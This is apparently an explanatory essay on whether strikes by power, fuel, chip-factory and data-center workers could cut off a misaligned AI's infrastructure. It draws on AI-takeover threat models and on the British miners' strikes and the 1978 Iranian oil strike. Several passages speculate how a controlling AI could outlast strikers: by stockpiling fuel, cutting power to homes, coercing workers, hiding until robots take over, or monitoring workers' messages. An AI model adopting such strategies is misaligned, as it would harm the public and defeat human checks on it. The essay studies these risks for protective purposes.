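# Strikes by power, chip factory and data center workers as a way to deny AI its infrastructure

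## Why would an AI depend on workers who could strike?

Infrastructure denial means depriving an opponent's systems of the electricity, cooling, chips or repairs they need. In AI safety, the opponent is usually a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such an AI runs on chips in data centers that need a lot of power and cooling. People still do much of the physical work of making those chips and keeping the data centers running. If enough of them refused, the AI would eventually lose computing power, without anyone having to track down its copies or break anything.

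Historians and economists have more than a century of evidence on how strikes affect supplies of coal, oil and electricity, but none on strikes against an AI. Any assessment has to rely on evidence from disputes between people, some of which is more relevant than the rest.

### Control without self-sufficiency

Suppose a misaligned AI has gained control of several large companies, or of a government ministry or two. The directors may keep their posts while the AI controls the accounts, drafts the orders and answers the mail. It can hire, dismiss, buy and sell, but it can't climb a pylon, so it pays someone to do that, as the company did before. Suppose the workers then find out that they are working for the AI and go on strike.

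Strikes by power, chip factory and data center workers would no longer matter once AI became self-sufficient, a term from Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI systems. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to maintain power plants and buildings just to keep running, and robots to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch chips in order to grow. An AI that could maintain a grid through robots would still not meet the definition while people do that work.

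In the same post, which first ran in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that AI systems might "maintain robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks." Strikes matter only in that period, after AI systems gain control and before they become self-sufficient. It could last years; Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee differ by decades on when self-sufficiency will come. It might also never occur, because an AI that foresaw the problem could stay quiet until robots did the essential jobs and strikes no longer threatened it. It is hard to say whether an AI could risk waiting that long while its developers trained its replacements.

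In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Cotra and Lee in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, though she said she didn't know the figure and wished somebody would map it. An AI would struggle to coerce or bribe that many people, but it would also be hard for them all to agree to stop work. Cotra pointed out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep it going.

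Lee described a halfway stage in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He didn't think people would put up with it, and hoped they wouldn't, so he was more or less predicting a strike.

### Strikes, lockouts and sabotage

A strike is a collective refusal to work. Workers can also refuse partially, through an overtime ban, in which they work only their contracted hours, or a work-to-rule, in which they slow most workplaces considerably by following every regulation to the letter. In a lockout, the employer refuses to let its workforce in during a dispute. Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, whereas a strike usually leaves equipment intact, so a power plant can restart when its crew comes back.

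These forms overlap in practice. The American union organizer Jerry Tucker taught workers to put pressure on employers from inside the plant, a method he called "running the plant backwards." When he tried it at the Staley works in Decatur, Illinois, in the mid-1990s, the company locked the workers out, according to a New Politics review of the book *Labor Power and Strategy*.

Lockouts are useful evidence about strikes because the plant loses the same workers either way. But the employer chooses when a lockout starts and can fill its warehouses and train its managers first, so output probably falls less than it would after a sudden walkout.

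### The chain from fuel to chips

An atlas by Globaia divides the physical supply chain behind AI into ten layers and 109 stages, from raw materials to AI services. Five links are enough to show where the chain depends on workers.

An AI's dependence on workers starts with the fuel for coal, gas and nuclear plants. Miners dig coal and uranium, drilling crews bring gas wells into production and service them, and others run the trains, ships and pipelines that carry the fuel. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants need no fuel, so the more of its power a country gets from them, the less a fuel strike threatens it.

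Power plant operators start and stop units and adjust their output from a control room, while maintenance crews look after pumps, valves and turbines. Each plant has a minimum crew, the smallest number of skilled people who can keep it running safely. Grid controllers match supply to demand from minute to minute, with a lot of help from automatic equipment, and line crews repair wires brought down by storms.

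In a data center, technicians replace failed servers and cables, and other tradespeople maintain the cooling and backup generators. The software largely runs itself, and an AI could presumably manage it alone.

The chips come from fabs, factories that make them on silicon discs called wafers. Fabs are among the most automated workplaces anywhere. A former chip worker argues in The Stansbury Forum's *What Does It Take to Win Power for Workers?* (2023) that their workers still have power, because the more sophisticated the machines are, the more they need skilled people to keep them running, and without those people the factories stop.

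Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could recover much of it by trial and error.

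Much of the work is also scattered across many places. Lee's examples are people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber optic cable, or who happen to be at a particular mine in Chile when they're needed there. Robots may do 99% of such a job and still leave the last 1% to someone on site.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing all the humans from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output by 100%. This is plainly true of farming, but electricity output would reach zero only after a delay, because a solar farm would keep supplying the grid the morning after its staff left.

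### Stock and flow

How soon a strike affects an AI depends on what the AI already has in place and what must arrive every day. Generators must produce electricity at the moment customers use it, and batteries cover only a small part of what a country needs. When generation falls short, grid operators resort to load shedding, which means planned, rotating power cuts that keep demand within the available supply. A strike inside power plants or grid control rooms can therefore have an effect quickly, if it has one at all.

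Fuel can be stored, so a power plant can keep running for a while after deliveries fall. If a coal plant burns *u* tons a day, still receives *r* tons a day and has *S* tons in its yard, the pile lasts *S* / (*u* − *r*) days. A pile worth 60 days of burning lasts 60 days if deliveries stop completely, and 120 days if half of them get through. A few trains that keep running can therefore make the pile last much longer.

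A strike at every chip factory in the world would immediately stop an AI's computing power from growing, but the AI would keep the chips already installed. The research group AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, works for about five to seven years. If the installed chips were of evenly mixed ages, between a seventh and a fifth of them would wear out each year. The early losses would be smaller than that because companies bought most of the chips recently.

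A strike by repair workers would usually take effect slowly, because well-maintained machines keep running and develop faults one at a time, but a large failure could make its effects immediate. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this kind of failure. Copies of an AI share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the same machines, so they can all fail together, and their recovery then depends largely on people. In the model, an AI that can't restore itself never drives the human population to zero, because it weakens as people decline. That protection can disappear once the AI can do its own repairs. The model makes simple assumptions about how the human and AI populations grow, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

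### Could an AI do without people anyway?

The best-known version of the dependence argument concerns extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because it needs people to run the power plants and make replacements for parts that break. It would also lose the supply chain for advanced chips, which is spread over the world and depends on skills that engineers pass on by apprenticeship.

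AI Impacts argues that even a very capable AI couldn't be sure it could work out how to do all this itself until it tried, and that an AI with long-term goals would be risking them on untested skills. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because running a chip factory also takes skills that most people lack.

AI Impacts says people would notice if an AI practiced this work first, because a semiconductor factory is harder to conceal than an AI's goals. This argument looks weaker than it did. Cotra expects fabs, their suppliers and AI companies to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can handle it. An AI that wanted to practice could then do so openly, with its owners' encouragement.

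AI Impacts also considers an AI that doesn't care whether it dooms itself. It argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, though murder-suicide happens among humans and remains a risk.

The objection most relevant to strikes is that an AI could enslave or persuade the people it needs until it has learned their skills. AI Impacts grants this, but doubts that an AI could win over all of the relevant people, who live in many countries and disagree about a great deal. Those it failed to persuade could strike. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation listed the ability to carry on without human support among four things an AI would need to cause extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied that an AI already in control would be in no hurry and could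 order some people to act against others. Vermeer and the Observatory could both be right, since an AI may need people to the end and still have plenty of ways to make them work.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post argued that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, that the interesting question is how many more, and that the post overstates the AI's difficulties by overlooking "obvious partial mitigations." Cotra describes two. An AI could run more copies of itself on the same hardware by distilling itself into smaller models or otherwise making its code more efficient. It could also replace scarce specialists with unskilled people who follow instructions through an earpiece.

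This criticism weakens the case for strikes more than it weakens the original argument. An AI that had killed everyone would have to manage alone forever, while one facing a strike would only have to outlast the strikers, and half-measures may be enough for that.

### Positional power

Positional power is the power workers have because stopping their task stops many others. The American labor economist John Dunlop saw it in the sudden unofficial strikes of the Second World War, and wrote in 1949 that a strategic position came from a worker's place in the process and was "not identical with skill."

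In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983), the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how far a stoppage in one industry would disrupt the rest. Wallace, Griffin and Rubin applied the idea to the United States in *The Positional Power of American Labor, 1963–1977* (1989). An August 2026 conference paper, *Structural Leverage at Work*, extends it from industries to occupations and examines, among other things, how far a disruption in one occupation spreads to those that depend on it. Occupation is the better unit for AI infrastructure because a control room operator and an accountant may work for the same power company.

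Perrone found, to his surprise, that positional power had some effect on wages but little on how often workers struck, New Politics reports. Perhaps the threat of a strike was enough, which Perrone called reserve power. But the threat can't fully explain higher wages, because later research cited by Nowak in *Strikes and decent work* found a 13% wage premium from striking itself. Still, an AI that understood its dependence on power engineers would presumably pay them very well.

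John Womack, a historian of Mexico, made the idea popular again among union organizers with *Labor Power and Strategy* (2023). He argues that modern production always combines several technologies, and that workers have the most leverage where those technologies connect. According to Labor Notes' *Labor Power and Strategy Helps Organizers Think Seriously About Chokepoints*, he wants workers at companies like Amazon to ask questions such as "Who repairs the robots?"

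But Womack also counts janitors and food service workers as strategic, and a review on the blog of his publisher, PM Press (2024), objects that the idea is less useful if it covers nearly everyone. The sociologist Katy Fox-Hodess (2023) raises a different objection in *No Magic Bullet*, which reports that dockworkers hold a strategic position in every port but have weak unions wherever unions in general are weak. In Colombia, their powerful national union collapsed overnight when the government privatized the ports. Even workers in a strategic position need an organization to strike together.

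A bargaining model in Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, leads to much the same conclusion. In the model, θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people, and γ is the damage people could do to it, as a fraction of the same output. An AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them a share of resources *x* only if *x* < 1 − θ + γ. Sabotage contributes to γ, while a strike withholds the part of output that depends on people, 1 − θ, which shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1.

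In the model, if the AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Suppliers keep their leverage when nobody can undercut them, for example because they act as a coalition, as workers do in a union. Even then, only those who control the input have leverage, and they may use it just for themselves. Power engineers, for example, could go back to work in return for good pay and conditions without winning anything for anyone else.

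### Onset, depth and duration

A miners' strike and a walkout at a chip factory can be compared by how soon the disruption begins (onset), how much supply it removes (depth) and how long it lasts (duration).

An American aerospace strike shows why the delay before a strike causes disruption and the length of that disruption need separate figures. *The Cost of Upstream Strikes* studies an aircraft plant whose own workers stayed on the job while members of another union struck further up the supply chain. Mass layoffs at the plant began 26 days into the strike. That delay depended on the plant's stock of parts, which modern factories deliberately keep low. Assembly costs rose by 47% during the strike and stayed high for months after it ended.

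Depth is probably the hardest of the three to judge in the case of an AI. Data centers use a small share of most countries' electricity. An AI with influence over the grid could keep them running through a deep shortage by letting homes and factories lose power, so a strike that removed a third of a country's power might not affect the AI at all. The shortage would affect everyone else first, including the strikers' families.

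People also depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that where hospitals, banks and logistics rely on AI, people may be legally and physically able to switch it off but unable to bear the disruption. Fox-Hodess has observed a similar problem in dock strikes, where the public is more likely to turn against a strike as its effects spread, and the state can then step in more easily. This pressure shortens strikes, and a short strike may end before power plants run out of coal.

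## How long did British miners' strikes take to cut the power supply?

British coal miners fought three national disputes between 1971 and 1985, when most of the country's electricity came from coal. The 1972 strike cut the power supply in about three weeks. In 1973–74 ministers rationed electricity before coal ran short, and in 1984–85 the miners struck for almost a year without causing any restrictions on electricity use.

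The miners worked for the state-owned National Coal Board, and most of them belonged to the National Union of Mineworkers. Their biggest customer was the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales. The best guide to the first two disputes is *'Governing in Hard Times'*, a doctoral thesis for which Hughes (2012) worked through the Cabinet papers. The best guide to the third is *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost*, published in History Today by David Metz, a civil servant at the Department of Energy during the strike.

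| | 1972 | 1973–74 | 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Overtime ban from November 1, 1971; strike from January 9 to February 28 | Overtime ban from November 12; strike in February and March | Strike from March 1984 to March 1985 |
| Coal's share of electricity | 75% | 63% | Over 80% |
| Coal at power stations at the start | About 7 weeks' supply | 20 million tons, or 12 weeks' winter supply | 23 million tonnes, or about 6 months' supply with other fuels at full use |
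| Time until restrictions | 3 weeks | 1 day for minor limits, 7 weeks for the three-day week | No restrictions |
| Cuts | Rotating power cuts, which lowered consumption by up to 30% | Electricity on three days a week for most businesses | None |
| Outcome | Pay rise of about 22% | Government lost an election; pay rise of 35% | Miners returned without a settlement |

### Three weeks in 1972

Ministers were fairly confident going into the 1972 strike. In October 1971 the power stations had held nine and a half weeks' worth of coal, and officials thought electricity would be safe unless a strike lasted more than two months. The Coal Board expected the miners to give up after about three weeks, partly because the union seemed unwilling to spend its reserves on strike pay. One official did warn that nobody had experienced a national coal strike since 1926.

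By then the miners were already running the stocks down with an overtime ban, which began ten weeks before the strike. When they walked out, the power stations had about seven weeks' supply left. Load shedding began on the weekend of January 29, although that supply should have lasted until the end of February.

The stations still had plenty of coal at that point. But the miners were picketing power stations, ports and depots as well as their own pits, and the Trades Union Congress had agreed that members of other unions would not cross their picket lines. Truck and train drivers turned back. This stopped coal from reaching the stations that needed it, and also kept out other supplies they needed to burn the coal already in their yards. Hughes reports that 6.1 million tons remained on February 9, of which only 3.8 million were usable. Five days later the usable amount was down to 2.6 million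 tons, or ten days' average consumption.

The fastest of the three disputes cut the power supply so quickly because transport workers refused to deliver to the power stations. If the miners had simply stayed at home, the stations could probably have kept going for several more weeks. The result surprised the miners as much as the government. The strike's most famous episode didn't affect the power supply. On February 10, some 15,000 pickets forced the police to close the gates of the Saltley depot in Birmingham, but the depot held coke, which power stations couldn't burn.

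By law, the Generating Board had to supply electricity and couldn't make planned cuts just to save coal unless the government first declared a state of emergency. Officials wanted the emergency in force by February 7. After almost two weeks of argument, ministers held out until midnight on the 9th because the electricity workers were in pay talks of their own and the public hadn't felt much hardship yet. Hughes concludes that the delay wasted coal and forced the government to give in.

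Once the cuts began, consumption fell by 20% on February 11 and by 30% on February 12, and the restrictions soon cut the power stations' coal use by 36%. By February 14 employers had laid off 800,000 people, nearly 4% of the employed workforce. Some large firms ran extra shifts on days when they had power, which kept total consumption higher than ministers had hoped.

The armed forces prepared to move coal, a task that needed more than 5,000 servicemen, but the Cabinet estimated that even this coal would run out within a few weeks. A court of inquiry then recommended a pay rise of about 22%. The union held out for further benefits before settling on February 19. It called off its pickets at once, and the rotating power cuts ended on March 1.

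The power cuts of 1972 didn't turn the public against the miners. In private polls for the Conservative Party, the share of people who thought the miners were justified rose from 54% on February 1 to 66% on February 14, after several days of widespread cuts. It probably helped that the miners' pay had fallen behind other workers' and that the press had started to say so. Power cuts can turn the public against strikers, though, and Fox-Hodess has observed the same of dock strikes.

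### The three-day week

Edward Heath's Conservative government spent much of the next 18 months preparing for another strike. By October 1973 the power stations held a record 20 million tons of coal, and six weeks' worth of the other supplies that had run short in 1972.

War in the Middle East then put oil supplies in doubt. Power station engineers banned overtime from November 1, and miners did the same from November 12. Ministers declared a state of emergency the next day, but the early limits covered little more than illuminated advertising and the heating of government buildings. In December, train drivers began a work-to-rule that slowed coal deliveries.

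On December 13 Heath announced the three-day week. From January 1, most businesses could use electricity on only three consecutive days a week and could not work longer hours on those days. Hospitals, supermarkets, telephone switchboards and newspaper presses were exempt. Households kept their supply, though Heath asked them to turn down the heating, and television broadcasts ended at 10:30 p.m.

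The three-day week was a rationing measure, meant to cut electricity use by 20% so that coal would last. People sometimes remember it as a strike by power workers, but power station workers in Britain had not walked out, as those in Northern Ireland would a few months later in the Ulster strike. The miners were still digging coal during normal hours. The government had considered a four-day week with rotating power cuts, but the engineers' overtime ban ruled this out because selective cuts required engineers on duty outside normal hours. Ministers also considered limiting each household to one heated room but dropped the idea because they couldn't enforce it.

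A business that goes from five days to three loses 40% of its working days. But Geoffrey Howe, a minister at the Department of Trade and Industry, told Parliament that manufacturing output in January might have fallen by only 20–25% (Hansard, 1974). If so, firms produced between a quarter and a third more than usual for each day on which they had power. Some presumably found work that people could do without electricity on the other days. In Hansard for the same day, an employment minister had no firm statistics but cited many signs that firms had raised their output per hour.

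Later estimates support this. In Hansard's *Three day working week*, Tony Benn, who became industry secretary after the election, put the loss of manufacturing output in the first quarter at up to a fifth, worth about £1,000 million. The economy as a whole suffered less. A Treasury answer in Hansard that July put gross domestic product for the quarter about 3.5% below its level a year earlier. More recently, the magazine Inside Story put the fall in GDP for the quarter at 2.7% and the fall in consumer spending at only 1%.

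The three-day week still did damage. The Bank of England's *Economic commentary* (1974) for March described output as heavily restricted by short-time working, and in September the Bank found that the rise in the second quarter had barely made up for the fall in the first. But an ordinary recession soon pushed output lower. According to Hansard (1977), total industrial production was lower in every month from April 1975 to September 1976 than in February 1974, in the middle of the three-day week. An economy can evidently keep going for months under this kind of rationing, so strikers can't assume that rationing alone will force the other side to settle.

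The miners began a full strike in February 1974, and Heath called an election for the end of the month. He lost his majority. The Labour government that replaced his raised miners' wages by 35%, according to Sky History's *The Three Day Week*, and the restrictions ended on March 7. The grid kept running throughout, so voters had voted Heath out before a coal shortage could force him from office. An AI in control of a government might not have to face an election.

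### How long 20 million tons of coal would last

The official figures for November 1973 are good enough to work out how many days the coal would have lasted, which is the usable stock divided by the difference between the coal burned and the coal delivered each day.

If 20 million tons was 12 weeks' supply, the stations were burning about 238,000 tons a day in winter. The Generating Board had to keep 6 million tons in reserve to balance stocks between stations, which left 14 million tons to use. With no deliveries, that would have lasted about 59 days (14,000,000 / 238,000).

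The overtime ban reduced deliveries without stopping them. The government's most pessimistic forecast was that the ban would cut the coal supply by 40% and bring stocks down to the reserve by the end of February, 108 days after it began. Working backward, this implies that about 108,000 tons a day would still have arrived (that the two numbers match is a coincidence):

14,000,000 / (238,000 − 108,000) = 108 days.

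The same sum shows what happens when one of the figures changes.

| Situation | Burned per day (tons) | Delivered per day (tons) | Days until the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliveries | 238,000 | 0 | 59 |
| No deliveries, with coal use cut by 20% | 190,000 | 0 | 74 |
| Overtime ban | 238,000 | 108,000 | 108 |
| Overtime ban and train drivers' work-to-rule | 238,000 | 90,000 | 95 |
| Overtime ban, with extra coal burned to save oil | 283,000 | 108,000 | 80 |
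| Overtime ban, with coal use cut by 20% | 190,000 | 108,000 | 170 |

Rationing adds only 15 days if nothing is arriving, but about two months if deliveries continue as they did during the overtime ban, because the stockpile then has to cover only the gap between use and deliveries. Rationing saves 48,000 tons a day, more than a third of the daily gap of 130,000 tons. A partial strike met with determined rationing can therefore go on for a very long time. The strikers can shorten it by stopping more deliveries, though each further ton they stop shortens it by less. With rationing in force, the stockpile would last 103 days instead of 170 if they stopped half of the remaining deliveries, and 74 days if they stopped all of them.

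The 170-day estimate is based on rationing from day one and on coal use falling in line with electricity use. But the three-day week began on January 1, when the stations would have used up about 6.5 million of the 14 million tons. The remaining 7.5 million would have lasted another 91 days, until the beginning of April. This roughly matches Heath's expectation in December, when he told the Cabinet that the government needed the three-day week to have any chance of surviving until the end of March.

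Switching fuels can make coal stocks last longer or run out sooner. In the autumn of 1973 ministers were short of oil and considered burning more coal instead. Saving a quarter of the power stations' oil this way would have used up the usable coal by the end of January instead of the end of February. An operator with spare oil-fired or nuclear plants can do the opposite and save coal, as the Generating Board did ten years later.

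British governments had to keep homes lit and factories open, which limited how much they could ration electricity. A misaligned AI that controlled the grid might not care about either. If it halved the rate at which power stations burned coal in 1973, the same 14 million tons would last 118 days with no deliveries, and more than three years if deliveries continued at the rate seen during the overtime ban.

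Data centers might have enough power even without coal. In February 1972 the Generating Board expected its oil, gas and nuclear stations to supply about a quarter of normal demand after the coal ran out, and in most countries data centers use less than a quarter of the electricity. It is less clear whether the grid would have stayed stable on so little power. Ministers told Parliament that nobody had experience of running the system at such low levels, and that even hospitals could not count on a supply.

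### Why the power stayed on in 1984–85

The Generating Board spent years preparing for the third dispute. *Crisis Management in the Power Industry*, an insider account of the Board by Ledger and Sallis, says that the picketing of 1972 had a lasting effect on it. The Board also remembered a 1975 interview in which Arthur Scargill, a leader of the Yorkshire miners, described attacking the power stations as the way to win a big strike. Scargill became president of the national union in 1982.

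In the summers of 1981 to 1983 the Central Electricity Generating Board moved surplus coal from the pits into its own yards, where strikers at the pits couldn't hold it back. History Today explains that the government, which bore the extra cost, was keen to have the coal in place before any strike, though the official reason was that the Coal Board had too much coal at the pithead. Stocks reached a record 34 million tonnes in October 1983. Winter demand and another overtime ban had brought them down to 23 million by March 1984, when the strike over pit closures began.

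Spring was a bad time to start a strike, because demand for electricity falls as the days get longer. The Board also brought back oil-fired stations built when oil was cheap, and ran its nuclear plants as hard as it could. With these measures, 23 million tonnes of coal would have kept the country supplied for about six months even if every miner had stopped work. Metz thinks the government's position would have been strong for only about half that time, since everyone could have seen the stocks shrinking and rationing would have had to start well before they ran out.

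The strike went on into its 51st week, so stockpiles and other fuels can't be the whole explanation. Many miners also kept working. The union's leaders never held a national ballot, and in Nottinghamshire, one of the largest coalfields, 73% of those who voted in a local ballot opposed a strike. At the end of March, about 60 of the country's 170 pits were working to some degree. These pits, and others that reopened later, supplied power stations with 300,000 tonnes of coal a week in early April, 450,000 by the end of May and 650,000 by September.

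These deliveries made the stockpile last much longer. To use up 23 million tonnes in six months, the stations would have had to burn about 885,000 tonnes a week. At that rate, deliveries of 300,000 tonnes a week would have made the stock last 39 weeks instead of 26, and deliveries of 450,000 would have made it last 53, longer than the strike. The stations must have burned less than 885,000 tonnes a week that summer, because stocks stopped falling, and they presumably burned more in winter. If deliveries held at the September rate until the strike ended, they came to roughly 27 million tonnes over the year, more than the stockpile at the start.

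The Board also needed its own workers' help. According to Jones's *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike*, it hoped to strip parts from a station in a strike-bound area to get other oil-fired stations running again. Persuading staff to do this kind of work was delicate, but it was possible partly because the moderate leaders of the power workers' unions feared that a victory for Scargill would undermine them. Some of the other unions that had stopped fuel supplies to support the miners in 1972 quietly helped to replace the lost fuel in 1984.

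By early autumn the Board was confident of getting through the winter, and in January 1985 it met record demand without power cuts. More miners went back to work from November onward, and on March 3 a union conference ordered a return to work without a settlement.

Metz argues that a united strike that began in the autumn would almost certainly have beaten the government. He is probably right that it would have caused power cuts. It is less clear that the cuts would have forced the government to back down, because it never had to try rationing, which had made supplies last weeks or months longer in 1974. Still, an operator has most reason to fear a strike like the one Metz describes, which starts when demand is rising and leaves no pits at work.

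The three disputes suggest that an operator who expects a strike can prepare to withstand it for months. In 1972 the authorities had a decent stock of coal but no plan for a blockade, and they lasted three weeks. By 1984 they had a larger stock, idle oil-fired plants and coal already in the right place, enough to last about six months even without the coal produced by miners who kept working. These preparations did not require unusual foresight. Officials were already planning for a coal strike in the autumn of 1971, but according to Ledger and Sallis, as cited by Hughes, nobody thought the danger great enough to justify a massive and uneconomic stockpile.

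An AI that expected resistance could make the same preparations, and its workers might not find them odd, because a full coal yard looks like ordinary prudence. The Generating Board could also justify filling its own yards on commercial grounds. How long the AI could hold out would depend on the fuel. Coal can be kept in a heap for months, but gas, which has since replaced it in Britain, is much harder to store beside a power station. Strikers can also reduce the stocks before they walk out, as the miners did with overtime bans. The 1971 ban helped cut the power stations' coal from nine and a half weeks' supply to seven while the miners were still drawing their basic pay.

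## What did the Iranian oil workers' strike of 1978 stop, and how?

Iranian oil workers struck on and off from September 1978 to February 1979, during the revolution that overthrew the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. By January they had cut oil output by 93% in Iran, then the world's second-largest oil exporter. Exports had stopped, drivers and households were short of fuel, and at least two power stations near Tehran had closed. The strikers then restarted some production for use within Iran but continued to withhold oil from export.

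The oil workers' main employer was the state, through the National Iranian Oil Company, so a strike over pay was also a dispute with the government. The most detailed account is *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018), a doctoral thesis in history that draws on secret police files, newspapers and interviews with 20 oil workers.

### Seven weeks with little effect

The strikes began with a protest on September 8, when some 200 workers at the Tehran refinery put up tents with their families in its parking lot to demand help with rents. On the same day, troops elsewhere in Tehran shot dead 79 demonstrators in a massacre known as Black Friday. Soldiers with two tanks came to clear the tents the following night. The next morning, 500 of the refinery's 1,500 employees went on strike, but the refinery kept running because white-collar staff stayed at work in the control rooms.

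Strikes reached the southern oil fields later that month. The secret police, Savak, listed 21 strikes between September 17 and 26, with about 11,000 strikers. Jafari also cites an estimate of 30,000 strikers by September 24. That estimate includes the Tehran refinery and the Gachsaran oil field, which are missing from Savak's list, but this probably explains only part of the gap. The strikes made no visible difference to national production, which averaged 6.05 million barrels a day in September, the highest monthly figure of the year.

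Workers at the big refinery at Abadan joined the strike in mid-October. By October 18, when the refinery's bus drivers walked out, the only departments still working were the control rooms and production units, which kept the oil flowing. Jafari, following the labor historian Marcel van der Linden, explains that such workers tend to join last because a sudden stop can damage a refinery and a safe shutdown takes a long time. Power plants and chip factories also run continuously, so their operators might hesitate for the same reason, and a strike there could involve many workers for weeks before it stopped any production.

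### From six million barrels a day to less than half a million

Iran's oil output fell within days at the end of October 1978. Time magazine reported that 37,000 strikers had cut it from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. US government statistics give monthly averages.

| Month | Output (million barrels a day) | Change from September | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1978 | 6.05 | | First strikes, mostly over pay and housing |
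| October | 5.49 | −9% | Abadan refinery joins; large walkout at the end of the month |
| November | 3.49 | −42% | Walkout continues, then a partial return |
| December | 2.37 | −61% | Renewed strike; exports stop on December 26 |
| January 1979 | 0.41 | −93% | Some production for home use; the shah leaves |
| February | 0.76 | −87% | The monarchy falls; strikes officially end on February 17 |
| March | 2.19 | −64% | Exports resume |
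| April | 3.80 | −37% | Recovery continues |

These averages are much higher than some other published figures. Resources' *OPEC and the World Oil Market* put November's output at 1.1 million barrels a day, even lower than Time's figure. Both were presumably low points during the strike, which lasted 15 days according to The Harvard Crimson's *Iranians Start Work Stoppage; Oil Revenues Fall Substantially*. Fifteen days at 1.1 to 1.5 million barrels a day and another fifteen at 5.5 to 5.9 million would average about 3.5 million. This only roughly matches the averages above, because the walkout began before the end of October.

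Estimates of Iran's lost oil output in early 1979 differ mainly because they use different baselines. Brookings' *What Iran's 1979 revolution meant for US and global oil markets* gives a fall of 4.8 million barrels a day by January, measured against the average for 1978, a year that already included months of strikes. Measured from September, the fall was 5.6 million. The Energy Information Administration's *Iranian petroleum supply disruption* puts the loss at about 6 million barrels a day for the whole first quarter, which looks too high, since the monthly averages imply 4.9 million.

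Many strikers went back to work in the second half of November. Production was just returning to normal when a new slowdown in early December cut it by 2 million barrels a day, a third of the usual output. By the end of the month Iran had stopped exporting oil.

Exports absorbed most of the fall in production. Iranians needed about 960,000 barrels a day in winter, only 16% of September's output, but shortages at home began long before production fell that far. On October 21 the radio announced a strike at the oil depots near Tehran, and thousands of drivers rushed to the gas stations, although national output that month was only 9% below September's. Drivers cannot use crude oil until refinery, pipeline and depot workers have handled it. British power stations had a similar problem in 1972, when they had coal in their yards that they could not burn.

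By January 6, production had fallen to about a quarter of what the country needed, according to a newspaper report cited in Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. More than half of all cars were off the road, and most families could not heat their homes.

Power stations also ran short of fuel, though there is less evidence about them. NZPA-Reuter's *Iran paralysed as people unite to force Shah out*, published on December 30, cites the Energy Ministry as saying that two stations in the Tehran suburbs had closed for lack of fuel. The head of the oil company warned that the country would run out of oil within a week. The closures came about 16 weeks after the first refinery strike but only about four weeks after the strike resumed in early December, which is close to the pace of the British miners' strike in 1972.

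### How the strikers organized

Oil workers made up about 81,000 of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 2.3%. Including subcontractors' employees, the share was 4.5%. This small group could disrupt the whole country because of its positional power, and *Reasons to Revolt* (Jafari, 2014) argues that the workers knew how much disruption they could cause.

The oil workers had no independent national union. Savak controlled the official unions, and few workers had ever taken part in a strike. Organizers therefore relied on personal contacts. Heshmat Re'isi, a political prisoner until early 1977, became an instructor at a training center in the Aghajari oil field. About 30 trainees from different wells came to him every three months, and he kept in touch with them after they went home. Workers from different refineries also got to know each other during major overhauls, and the industry's internal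 telephone network connected its sites.

Savak had infiltrated the industry, but the speed of the strikes still surprised Savak's chief. An AI that could read every message on the company's network would probably have predicted the strikes. It might have learned less about what happened on the street corners of Abadan, where oil workers met their neighbors to swap news and leaflets.

Elected committees took over from these informal networks in the autumn. In Ahwaz, white-collar workers chose 60 representatives by signing next to candidates' names on a list on the wall. Abadan's blue-collar workers had a 13-member committee, and workers at the Tehran refinery formed a 12-member committee of blue- and white-collar workers. A syndicate for the whole industry followed in late November, but most of its support was at the Tehran refinery, and no single body could call or end a national strike.

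At first the workers mostly wanted better pay and housing. In September, blue-collar workers in the southern fields presented 48 demands, beginning with a 50% raise. By late October oil workers also wanted an end to martial law, freedom for all political prisoners and the dissolution of Savak. They wanted Iranians to replace the foreigners who held many of the senior jobs. In December they demanded that the shah go.

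Jafari attributes this to the revolution changing how workers saw their grievances. Many blamed the state for an August fire that killed more than 400 people at a cinema in Abadan, although much of the evidence points to Islamist activists. Younger workers pressed for political demands, while older ones often wanted to limit the demands to pay. An AI that settled a pay dispute generously might therefore face another strike over political demands that money could not meet.

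### What the government tried

The government first tried to end the strikes by offering money. In early October the oil company raised housing and food allowances, and most strikes ended quickly. The government also gave 900,000 civil servants a 25% raise, at a cost of $1.5 billion a year. Each settlement ended one dispute but encouraged workers elsewhere to strike, and on October 5 more than 50,000 government employees walked out. By November, Time reported, many of those who had won raises were not getting their paychecks because Finance Ministry staff were on strike too.

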